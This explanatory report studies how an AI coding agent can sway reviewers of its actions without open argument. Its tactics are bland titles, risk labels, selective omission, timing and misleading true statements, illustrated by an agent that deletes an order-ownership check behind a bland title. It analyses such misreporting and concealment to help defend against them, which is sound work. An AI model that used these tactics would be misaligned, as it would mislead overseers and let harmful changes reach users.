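# How an AI Model Can Influence Reviewers of Its Actions Without Arguing Its Case

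## What a reviewer sees and how a decision can be swayed without argument

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files, run commands or send messages as well as produce text. People who use agents usually have at least some of the work checked. Someone approves a plan, confirms a command, reads the finished work or investigates afterwards what happened, and increasingly a second model does part of this. Action review is any such check on what an agent proposes to do or has done. The reviewer is the person or model that approves, rejects or audits the action.

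Much of what the reviewer reads comes from the agent under review. The agent words the plan, labels the command and writes the summary, and it has some control over how much there is to read and when the reviewer is asked to decide. It can do all this without arguing for approval. In this report, a channel is any feature of what reaches the reviewer, other than an open argument, that can change the decision. Channels include labels and framing, selective disclosure, the amount and order of the material, flattery and emotional appeals, and timing.

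### One task at four points of review

Suppose a developer who runs a web shop asks an agent to speed up the page where customers look at their past orders. The agent stores ready-made copies of the page, but it also removes the check that a visitor owns the order on display, so anyone with an account can now read other people's orders. This is an ordinary kind of harm, caused by a few missing lines in a change that otherwise does what the developer wanted.

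A reviewer can first catch the problem at plan approval, before any code changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves that plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement for a competing product. The agent writes the whole plan. The developer can also open the existing code, which the agent didn't write, but the approval step doesn't require it. If the plan reads "cache the order page", the ownership check may never come up. Approving the plan can also reduce later review. One option on Claude Code's menu accepts the plan and starts auto mode, which stops routine permission prompts, while another accepts the plan but still requires approval for each edit.

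In Claude Code's manual mode, the software asks for permission before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The request for a shell command contains the command and a description of it, both of which Anthropic lists among the inputs that the model supplies. The computer runs only the command, so a developer who reads only the description is relying on the agent to have described the command accurately.

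In auto mode, the usual starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, a second model called the classifier takes the developer's place. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups), but not the tools' results. The classifier does not review ordinary edits inside the project folder, so in our example the edit that deletes the ownership check could well reach the pull request before any person or model has judged it.

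A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a title and a description, that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges it. GitHub's Copilot coding agent opens the pull request and tags the user for review when it finishes. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) explains that the agent also revises the title and description as it responds to feedback. The agent therefore writes the summary that the reviewer sees in every round of review. The self-report, the agent's closing message about what it did, usually covers the same information, and it can be incomplete even if every sentence is accurate.

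Alongside the description, the reviewer sees the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds to and removes from files. The agent wrote the new lines, but software computes the comparison, so a deleted check shows up as deleted lines however the agent worded the description. The diff is therefore much better evidence than the title, though it takes much more work to read.

Audits happen after the fact, perhaps once a customer has complained. An auditor would naturally turn to the execution log, the record of the agent's actions that the surrounding software keeps. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that every commit (a saved set of changes) by its agent now carries a permanent link to the logs of the session that produced it. GitHub suggests using the link during code review and later audits, and it also lets people open the logs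 while the agent is still working.

Logs include whatever commentary the agent wrote, so an auditor who reads the commentary but skips the commands is still relying on the agent's account. A log is also independent only if the agent can't alter it. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from writing to Claude Code's session transcripts by default, though the agent can read them. Storing the log where the agent has no access would protect it better.

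### Manipulation and its relatives

Not every channel is manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Google DeepMind, provides definitions that later work on AI models builds on. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

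Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach uses both by citing good evidence about exercise and shaming the client's body.

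*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, keeps this scheme and adds nudging alongside it. A nudge changes the context in which someone meets their options, known as the choice architecture. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, require that a nudge forbid nothing and leave economic incentives roughly unchanged. The standard example is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Choosing the order of the options on an approval menu would also be a nudge.

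Philosophers disagree about what turns an influence into manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight, and plans to spend the evening drinking. The person's friends share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will see them but hiding their plan to discourage the drinking. Even if every article is true and staying sober is the better choice, the friends have manipulated the person, who had no chance to take that plan into account. If other friends had openly paraded martinis past the person, that would have been temptation, which the person could have weighed like any other consideration. On this account, a nudge is manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, so a nutrition label, which is open and exploits no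 weakness, is not manipulative.

The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the state it tries to produce in a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an early version of his view, in which manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short when too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. This last case fits action review especially well, because a reviewer can have only true beliefs about a change and still be looking at the wrong part of it.

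Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are also a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, since they happen in plain view and most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knows about the pressure has been either coerced or moved by bad reasons. This seems to dismiss such cases a little too quickly for our purposes, since a permission prompt that appears for the fifth time hides nothing and may still wear a reviewer down. In practice, it is more useful to define manipulation broadly, as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning instead of informing it, whether or not the influence is hidden.

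Someone can also influence a decision without deceiving the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Joel Rudinow, in which a malingerer convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to a psychiatric ward, where the psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him because hospital rules require it when an officer asks. The malingerer influenced the psychiatrist's decision by changing her situation rather than her beliefs. Bulk and timing can influence a reviewer in the same way. The reviewer may approve an action because the queue is long and the deadline is close, without believing anything false.

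### Why an argument is easier to check than a label

The agent in the web shop example could have written in the pull request that it removed the ownership check because the page already requires a login. This is a bad argument, but the developer can confirm its premise (the page does require a login) and reject its inference (having an account doesn't make someone the owner of a given order). Akbulut and colleagues treat being open to such checks as the mark of rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

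Now suppose the title is just "Speed up order page". This is true, so there is nothing to refute, but it classifies the change as performance work. A developer who accepts that category without thinking about it will look for slow queries and not for missing security checks. An omission is even harder to examine, because the reviewer first has to think of the question that the missing fact would have answered.

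Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too vague to be useful. When a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also disclose the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on dependable assumptions about why things are in front of them, and that an influence counts as hidden when it defeats those assumptions. Reviewers make similar assumptions. They expect a description to match its command and a summary to mention anything dangerous. Because these expectations are reasonable and save a great deal of time, a reviewer is unlikely to notice when one fails.

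Some experimental evidence suggests that people are influenced less when the influence is pointed out to them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named the model's tactics turn by turn, highlighted the relevant wording and pointed out the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without it. This is a large effect, but it is hard to say how much of it came from recognising particular tactics, because the interface also revealed the model's ulterior motive. People who saw the disclosures rated the model as less reliable and less ethical, so general distrust may account for part of the drop. The study also involved chats about personal decisions, which are quite different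 from code review.

Open argument can also lead a reviewer to a bad decision. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that perfectly rational persuasion can do harm when the person lacks a relevant fact. For example, someone might accept good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing about the child's allergy. An agent that argues soundly from half the record puts its reviewer in that position. Being able to check an argument also helps only if someone checks it.

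### Effect and intent

Whether a channel changed a decision is a separate question from why the agent produced it. People easily confuse the two because the word "manipulation" suggests intent.

The effect is the easier of the two to study. Researchers can show comparable reviewers the same code change with different descriptions and compare their decisions, without any theory of what happened inside the model. Scanning the text for manipulative language is a poor substitute. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they talked to a model about everyday questions, with a hidden incentive in some conditions. They then applied the prompts from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. In DeepMind's experiments,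 too, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success.

The bland title on the order-page change could have come about in at least three ways. The agent may have made an honest mistake and never understood that the lines it removed protected anything. In that case, the log might show that it never looked at how the check worked, and its errors elsewhere should sometimes make its work look better than it is and sometimes worse.

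Or the title may reflect a habit that training rewarded. Smith and colleagues note that training on human preferences can inadvertently favour agreeable or sycophantic answers, so manipulation can emerge without malicious instruction. The evidence for a habit is a slant that appears consistently across many unrelated tasks, including ones where nothing is at stake, and that changes when developers change what they reward.

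The remaining possibility is that the model was pursuing a goal of its own and worded the title to get the change approved. This is the most serious explanation and needs the most evidence. If it is correct, the slant should appear only where an honest description would hinder the goal, and it might also depend on whether the model expects anyone to read the log. Testing this requires controlled experiments that vary the stakes. A single misleading summary isn't enough to establish it. An experiment that gives a model a covert goal isn't enough either, because it shows how the model behaves with such a goal, not whether it would have one unprompted.

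The definitions differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues think it does. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the recipient, though the later DeepMind paper describes manipulation as deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports positions in between. Marcia Baron thinks it can be enough to want one's way and be reckless about the means. Michael Klenk sees the manipulator as negligent about whether their method gives the other person any real reason to comply.

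The same entry describes an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately. Training on human approval is somewhat similar, because phrasings that win approval persist even if nobody chose them for that reason.

Whatever the cause, the web shop merges the same faulty code and the same customers lose their privacy. But the cause affects what to do next. More testing may be enough to deal with mistakes, while a trained habit calls for different training. If the model has a goal that conflicts with the review, nothing it writes is safe to rely on, including its explanation of the incident. It therefore makes sense to judge a channel by its effect on decisions and to make claims about intent only where there is separate evidence.

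### Inspect, notice, object

To stop a harmful action, a reviewer has to look at it, recognise the harm and then act on that recognition. Each step depends on the one before, which gives a simple piece of accounting:

P(harm stopped) = P(inspect) × P(notice | inspect) × P(object | inspect and notice)

The vertical bar means "given that". Inspecting means looking at the action itself, here the deleted lines in the diff, and not at its description. The last factor matters, since a reviewer can see a problem and let it through anyway because the release is due or the agent sounded so sure of itself.

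Suppose, for illustration, that the developer looks at the relevant lines half the time, recognises the problem in 60% of those cases, and objects in 90% of the cases where they recognise it. The chance of stopping the harm is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that get through, is 73%, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

If something about the presentation halves inspection, from 0.5 to 0.25, the result falls to 0.135. If inspection stays at 0.5 and objection becomes perfect, so that the developer acts on every problem they recognise, the result rises only to 0.30. Encouraging reviewers to speak up would therefore accomplish very little in this example. Perfect noticing alone would give 0.45, and perfect inspection alone would give 0.54. Raising a factor to 1 divides the total by that factor's old value, so the weakest step offers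 the most room for improvement.

A channel can also act on more than one factor. A reassuring title might make the developer less likely to open the diff and, if they open it, less likely to see a deleted check as a danger. Suppose the chance of opening the diff drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of then noticing the danger drops from 0.6 to 0.45. With the other factors unchanged, these two modest drops reduce the chance of stopping the harm by 40%, from 0.27 to 0.162. An experiment that measured only whether people opened the diff would find a 20% drop, half the total effect.

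The factors may also shift together for other reasons. Developers who open a diff because something seemed off are probably better at finding the problem than developers who open every diff because a company rule requires it. Raising the inspection term to 1 could therefore lower the noticing term, making the true gain smaller than the formula suggests when the other terms are held fixed.

Adding more checks may help less than expected. Three reviews before the merge, each with a 27% chance of stopping the harm, would together stop about 61% of cases if they failed independently (1 − 0.73³). But there's little reason to expect independence if the agent calls its work a simple speed-up in the plan, the command descriptions and the pull request. A reviewer who accepted that account once is more likely to accept it again.

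## Labels, descriptions and the framing of choices

A title such as "Speed up order page" affects a review by shaping what the reviewer expects to find in the diff. Psychologists have long known that the wording and arrangement of a choice can change what people decide, even when the facts stay the same.

### Frames, anchors and defaults

Framing means presenting the same facts in different words or against a different reference point. The best-known demonstration is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which 152 people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option.

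A different group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% took the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to a change in reference point. When outcomes are described as lives saved, people tend to start from 600 deaths and see 200 survivors as a gain to secure. When outcomes are described as deaths, they tend to start from no deaths and see 400 deaths as a loss that they will gamble to avoid. An agent faces a similar choice of words when it can report either that 97 of 100 tests pass or that three fail.

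Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or judgement presented and adjust too little. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. Since a meaningless number influenced these estimates, the words "low risk" at the top of a request could plausibly influence a reviewer's judgement too.

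A default is what happens if a person does nothing. In a 2003 online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% remained donors when they had to opt out. Some people may keep the default because changing it takes effort, and others because they read it as advice.

These experiments gave people no good reason to respond to the presentation, but an agent's description usually carries information, so relying on it is sensible most of the time.

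### Purposes, risk labels and options

The closest large studies of approval requests are about phone apps. When an app requests access to the camera or the user's location, its developer can include a short explanation for the user to read before allowing or denying access. The party seeking approval therefore writes part of the request, much as an agent does when it describes a command for a reviewer.

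Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, had 473 people try mock-ups of 30 apps, with and without a stated purpose for their permission requests. Stating a purpose multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73. The purposes were reasonable, so some of the extra approvals may have been good decisions. A more worrying result for action review is that 37% of participants thought the explanation came from the phone's operating system, when the app's developer had supplied it. A developer who makes the same mistake about an AI agent's permission prompt will treat the agent's description as if independent software had written it.

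In a later experiment, *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) varied the wording of permission requests across 960 people. The most effective addition was a promise not to collect personal data or transfer it off the phone, which raised the odds of approval by 43%, although participants had no evidence that it was true. For a typical participant, this raised the chance of approving from about 64% to about 72%. Telling people that they could change the permission later raised the odds by 28%.

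A polite request in the app's own voice ("We would like access") lowered the odds of approval by 29% compared with an impersonal statement that the permission was needed, perhaps because politeness made the permission sound optional. Giving a specific purpose ("to scan your documents") instead of a vague one ("to work correctly") made no significant difference to approval, though it left people feeling better informed. Approval was also practically the same whether the request described what the permission would make possible or what would stop working without it (odds ratio 1.03). That contrast is fairly close to the one between gains and losses in the disease problem, so the disease problem is a poor guide to how far switching between gains and losses will shift an approval. The only changes that clearly raised approval here were the added claims about safety and control.

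"Low risk", "read-only" and "easy to undo" are claims of this kind. If the agent assigns the label, the label deserves no more trust than the rest of the agent's text. Participants in the phone experiments imagined using an app, and the experiments concerned personal privacy, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for someone supervising an agent.

The name of an action can also suggest a purpose. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, with data from more than 40,000 plays. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the threat players missed most often was a command to run a script called "analyze". Two thirds of players approved it even though the malicious script was on screen above the prompt. The routine name is a likely reason,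 but the game did not show other players the same script under a different name. Time pressure must also account for some of the errors.

The options an agent offers can also influence the reviewer. If the web shop's agent asks whether to store copies of the order page for five minutes or for an hour, the developer will probably pick one and may never consider whether to store them at all. The design of the buttons might matter too. Elbitar and colleagues examined 428 screens on which real apps explained a permission, and found that 19% made the button for going ahead more prominent than the one for declining. They kept the buttons the same throughout their experiment, so it didn't measure how much a more prominent button helps the apps.

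### What code reviewers look for

Experiments on code review resemble the web shop example more closely. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an earlier reviewer's comment steers the next reviewer. Most review tools show comments to everyone immediately, so a comment about one kind of bug might make people better at finding that kind and worse at finding others. Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two matching bugs.

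In one change, the comment was about a missing check for null (an absent value) in the data passed to a method. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume the calling code has dealt with it. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. This is a large effect, but its exact size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

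The other three comparisons found no significant difference. In the same change, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who did not see it. In the other change, the comment was about a mishandled corner case, which reviewers normally look for. With that comment, 10 of 22 developers found the matching bug, compared with 8 of 25 without it. For the unrelated bug, the figures were 13 of 22 and 16 of 25.

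Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of things they would have overlooked and don't distract them from the rest. The evidence that comments work as reminders is good, but the evidence that they don't distract is weaker. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 20, and in both changes the developers who saw a comment did slightly worse on the unrelated bug. The experiment also tested only correct comments from another reviewer, not a reassuring title from the change's author.

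In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) changed the reviewers' instructions instead. They gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two security flaws. It could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. One group just reviewed the code. Another also read a definition of a vulnerability and was told that the researchers were interested in security issues.

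Of the 41 developers who had the security instruction, 19 found the log problem and 25 found the weak password algorithm. Of the 33 without it, 1 found the log problem and 7 found the weak algorithm. Two further groups received the same instruction plus a checklist, which had 22 general items for one group and seven items chosen to fit this change for the other. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, even though both contained items that pointed to the flaws.

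All the reviewers saw the same short piece of code, so the instruction probably worked mainly by changing what they noticed. This fits the explanations from developers who didn't get the instruction, who often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been thinking about structure and readability, and another assumed that someone else would assess security. Other developers didn't know enough, which no instruction about focus can fix, and 22 of the 41 developers who got the security instruction still missed the log problem.

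This suggests that a bland title could do damage by giving the reviewer no reason to think about security, without having to talk anyone out of a suspicion. The developers without the instruction started in roughly that position. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment saw a misleading title.

### How well agents describe their own code

If agents' descriptions were nearly always accurate and complete, relying on them would do little harm. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests that five agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the code:

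score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope compares the description's length with the amount of code that changed. File type checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. Task type compares the description's language with the type of work, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Two of the researchers also judged 600 pull requests by hand, and the team used these judgements to choose a cut-off of 0.61, below which they counted the mismatch as serious. This flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%.

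The researchers classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand, according to what was wrong with the description. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0% it understated the scope by omitting significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or generic text. The sample included many mismatches that the scoring method had already flagged, so a method that missed different kinds of mismatch might have produced different percentages. For the web shop, understated scope is the relevant category.

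Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged pull requests that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. The results for individual agents make it doubtful that reviewers catch most bad descriptions.

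| Agent | Share flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% (234) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 4.5% (31) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.9% (2) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% (128) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 0.4% (11) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot produced more than half of the flagged pull requests, and reviewers accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests. Much of this work was probably unfinished. Of the Copilot mismatches that the researchers classified by hand, 74% claimed changes that did not exist, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases announcing that work has just begun. Rejecting an empty pull request doesn't take much vigilance. For the other four agents, the acceptance rates work out at about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest.

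Even the rejections don't show that reviewers noticed the mismatch. The study is observational, and an agent that describes its work badly may also have written bad code, which reviewers would have reason to reject regardless of the description.

The scoring method also missed 45% of the serious mismatches in the hand-labelled sample (recall 0.548), and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms (precision 0.742). Adjusting the 406 flags for both figures gives about 550 serious mismatches, or 2.4% of the collection. This correction is crude because the labelled sample was not a simple random one.

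Under the formula, a description that gets full marks for file type and task type but zero for scope scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is above the cut-off. "Speed up order page" could therefore pass even if the method scored it as much too brief for the change. Its scope score might not be low at all, since the deleted ownership check was only a few lines long. The 1.7% measures fairly crude mismatches, so we can infer little from it about how often an accurate description leaves out the one line that matters.

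Another study from January 2026, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), reports more favourable results for agents' descriptions. It compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The study used language models to convert each description and each diff into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how similar the two were. With one model, CodeBERT, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. Agents also scored slightly higher on three other measures.

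The two studies are compatible, since descriptions can be good on average while a small percentage are badly wrong. But the second study sampled only merged work, so it leaves out whatever reviewers rejected. Its similarity measure is also too coarse to detect small omissions reliably. At least three quarters of the descriptions in each group scored above 0.9 on CodeBERT, and a missing sentence about a deleted check would probably change a score very little. When Gong and colleagues tried a different embedding model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. High similarity on this kind of measure shows that a description is about the right subject, but it doesn't show whether the description is complete, which a reviewer also needs to know.

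Style also varies between agents. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, examined 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents. OpenAI Codex used the most headings and lists and had the highest merge rate, 82.6%. Cursor's descriptions were especially polite, but Cursor received the largest share of negative comments. Well-organised descriptions tended to get faster reviews. Headings may help reviewers, or Codex may simply make smaller changes that are easier to approve. The five agents differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which explanation is right.

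In this study, half of the completed Codex pull requests were merged or closed within 0.02 hours, a little over a minute. Some developers may have checked the work in Codex's own interface beforehand, but a minute on GitHub is not long enough to read much code. Codex also wrote 72% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues scored, so the overall acceptance rate they found, 80.0%, may partly reflect how often developers merge an agent's work without reading it closely. All of this data dates from 2025 or earlier, and the agents have changed a great deal since, so the differences between products may no longer hold.

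### Making reviewers less dependent on the description

The remedy with the best experimental support is to tell reviewers what to look for. The instruction that Braz and colleagues used took little effort to write and greatly increased detection. An organisation could similarly attach its own question to certain kinds of change. For example, it could place "Who can see this after the change?" above the agent's title on any change that touches customer data. The experiment covered only a single review, though, and developers who see the same question every day may stop reading it. On this evidence, a long checklist does not seem worth the effort.

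Automatic consistency checks have been only partly tested. Gong and colleagues measured how well their method agreed with human judgements, but they did not show its warnings to reviewers and see whether decisions improved. They recommend that reviewers confirm that the diff is not empty, ask whether the description is too short for the amount of code, and look for template phrases. Software could do all of this before a person opens the pull request. This would save time on unfinished work, but it would probably not catch the web shop's missing ownership check. People would soon learn to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms, as the embedding model did.

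Another option is to have a separate tool write a neutral description from the diff, without access to the agent's own account. For the order page, it might report "stores copies of the order page; removes the check on who owns an order". None of the studies above tested whether such descriptions help reviewers find more problems. A model that writes summaries can itself be swayed by framing, and the agent chose the names and comments inside the code. Facts that ordinary software can compute are safer. For example, software could report that the change deletes code from a file that controls access. The agent would have no say in the wording, and that report would have been enough to raise the right question here.

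Permission prompts could likewise clearly label the text that the agent wrote, which might prevent the confusion about authorship that phone users showed. They could also omit claims such as "easy to undo" unless the software has checked them, and avoid preselecting approval. Elbitar and colleagues recommend checking the promises that apps make in their requests, but they did not test how this would affect people's decisions.

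Reviewers can also read the change before its description, though the experiments above did not test this either. Spadini and colleagues considered hiding earlier comments until a reviewer had finished, as some scientific journals do, and found no evidence that would justify it. However, their result concerns comments from other reviewers, and an author's account of its own work is more likely to be slanted. Code is hard to judge without knowing what it is for, but in the web shop, the developer already knows because they wrote the request. They could reread the request, go through the diff, note what it does, and only then compare their note with the agent's title. Anthropic similarly withholds the agent's own messages from the classifier that judges actions in Claude Code's auto mode, though the classifier still receives any names the agent has chosen for its files and scripts.

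## Leaving out facts that matter

A developer who doubts a title can check it against the diff, but when the agent leaves out a fact, every sentence in its report may be true and the developer has no claim to check. Economists have argued that leaving things out should still often fail to mislead people, because those who know that someone is choosing what to tell them can draw conclusions from what is missing.

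### What silence reveals in theory

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. They considered sellers who know how good their products are and can either prove it or say nothing, but can't lie. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Under certain conditions, buyers learn everything the sellers know about quality, even if no law requires sellers to speak.

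The same reasoning applies to an agent and its reviewer. Suppose the harm from a proposed change is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. The agent knows the harm and can either prove it to the reviewer or leave it out. It wants the reviewer's estimate to be as low as possible.

At first, the reviewer estimates the harm of an undisclosed change at 5, the average of the whole range. Every agent whose change has a harm below 5 does better by disclosing it. Only agents with changes above 5 then stay silent, so a reviewer who has followed the reasoning should raise the estimate to 7.5. That gives agents with changes between 5 and 7.5 a reason to disclose, which moves the estimate to 8.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to 10. In the end only agents with the most harmful changes stay silent, and the reviewer should assume the worst of any agent that does. Economists call this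 process unravelling.

It depends on several assumptions. The agent must know the harm, be able to prove it without effort, and be unable to lie about it. The reviewer must know that the agent has the information, know that it wants a low estimate, and reason correctly through the whole chain. Easy proof is fairly realistic in software, since an agent can point to the lines it deleted. The least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer knows there is something to disclose. The reviewer in the example notices the missing number because they are waiting for it, but the web shop's developer isn't expecting to hear about the ownership check, so they don't notice that the summary leaves it out.

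In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye raised a different objection while explaining why company managers withhold information from investors. Investors often can't tell whether a manager has any information to withhold, and in Dye's model a manager who has none can't prove it. An agent may likewise say nothing about the harm because it never investigated. Reviewers may not be able to tell that agent from one that investigated, found something bad and kept quiet.

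Suppose the reviewer knows that the agent is informed only half the time. Informed agents disclose if the harm is below some threshold t and stay silent if it is above t. The reviewer who meets silence is then facing a mixture of uninformed agents, whose average harm is 5, and informed agents between t and 10, whose average harm is (t + 10)/2. Writing x for t/10, a share 1 − x of the informed agents stay silent, so the reviewer's best estimate is:

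[5 + (1 − x) × 5(1 + x)] / [1 + (1 − x)] = (10 − 5x²) / (2 − x)

An agent at the threshold gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal its own harm, 10x. Rearranging gives x² − 4x + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Agents whose harm is above about 5.86 can therefore stay silent, and the reviewer will treat their harm as 5.86.

The reviewer's estimate is correct on average over all the silent agents. But about 29% of those agents are hiding something, and the average harm in that group is 7.9.

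If the agent is informed with probability p, the equation becomes px² − 2x + 1 = 0. The threshold rises to about 7.6 when p is 0.9 and to about 9.1 when p is 0.99. Evidence that the agent knew about a problem therefore leaves it less room to hide one. Execution logs sometimes provide that evidence. If the log shows that the web shop's agent read the file containing the ownership check before the edit, ignorance becomes a less convincing explanation for its silence, though the agent may have read the file without understanding it.

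### How people respond to silence

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in laboratory experiments published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high guess. If unravelling were complete, only players with a 1 would stay silent, and the guess after silence would be 1. A guesser who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3, the average.

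Over 45 rounds, players reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Withholding helped the players who did it, because guesses after silence were too high on average. Their expectations of those guesses were also accurate on average, so they weren't just getting lucky. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round, but reviewers rarely get that kind of feedback. The web shop's developer might not hear about the missing check until a customer complains months later, if at all.

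These players also knew exactly what the other person was withholding. Most reviewers don't know which fact is missing, so they will probably do worse.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 films released in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Films that distributors kept from critics until release earned 10–30% more at the domestic box office than otherwise similar films, even though distributors usually withhold a film because they expect bad reviews. This is a correlation, and distributors may withhold the films whose audiences care least about critics, but the result is hard to reconcile with filmgoers assuming the worst about films that critics haven't seen.

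Reviewers can make the problem worse by penalising honesty. If a developer rejects a change when the model discloses that it removes a check, but approves the same change when the model doesn't mention the removal, training that rewards approval will favour leaving such facts out.

### Misleading with true statements

An agent can also state a true fact in place of the one it leaves out. Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) call this paltering. In their example, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its manager expects them to be flat next year. To suggest that growth will continue, the manager mentions the ten years of growth and leaves out the forecast. The listener has heard a fact that sounds relevant, and so has less reason to notice that another is missing.

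Rogers and colleagues surveyed executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, and more than half said they had paltered in at least some of their negotiations. In later experiments, people who paltered considered it more ethical than lying outright, but the people they misled saw little difference between the two once they found out. Paltering could get negotiators a better deal, but it damaged their reputation if the other side discovered it.

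Suppose the web shop's developer asks whether the new order page is secure, and the agent replies that the page requires a login and that all the existing tests pass. Both statements are true, but the agent hasn't said whether the page is secure, and a developer in a hurry could easily take the reply as a yes.

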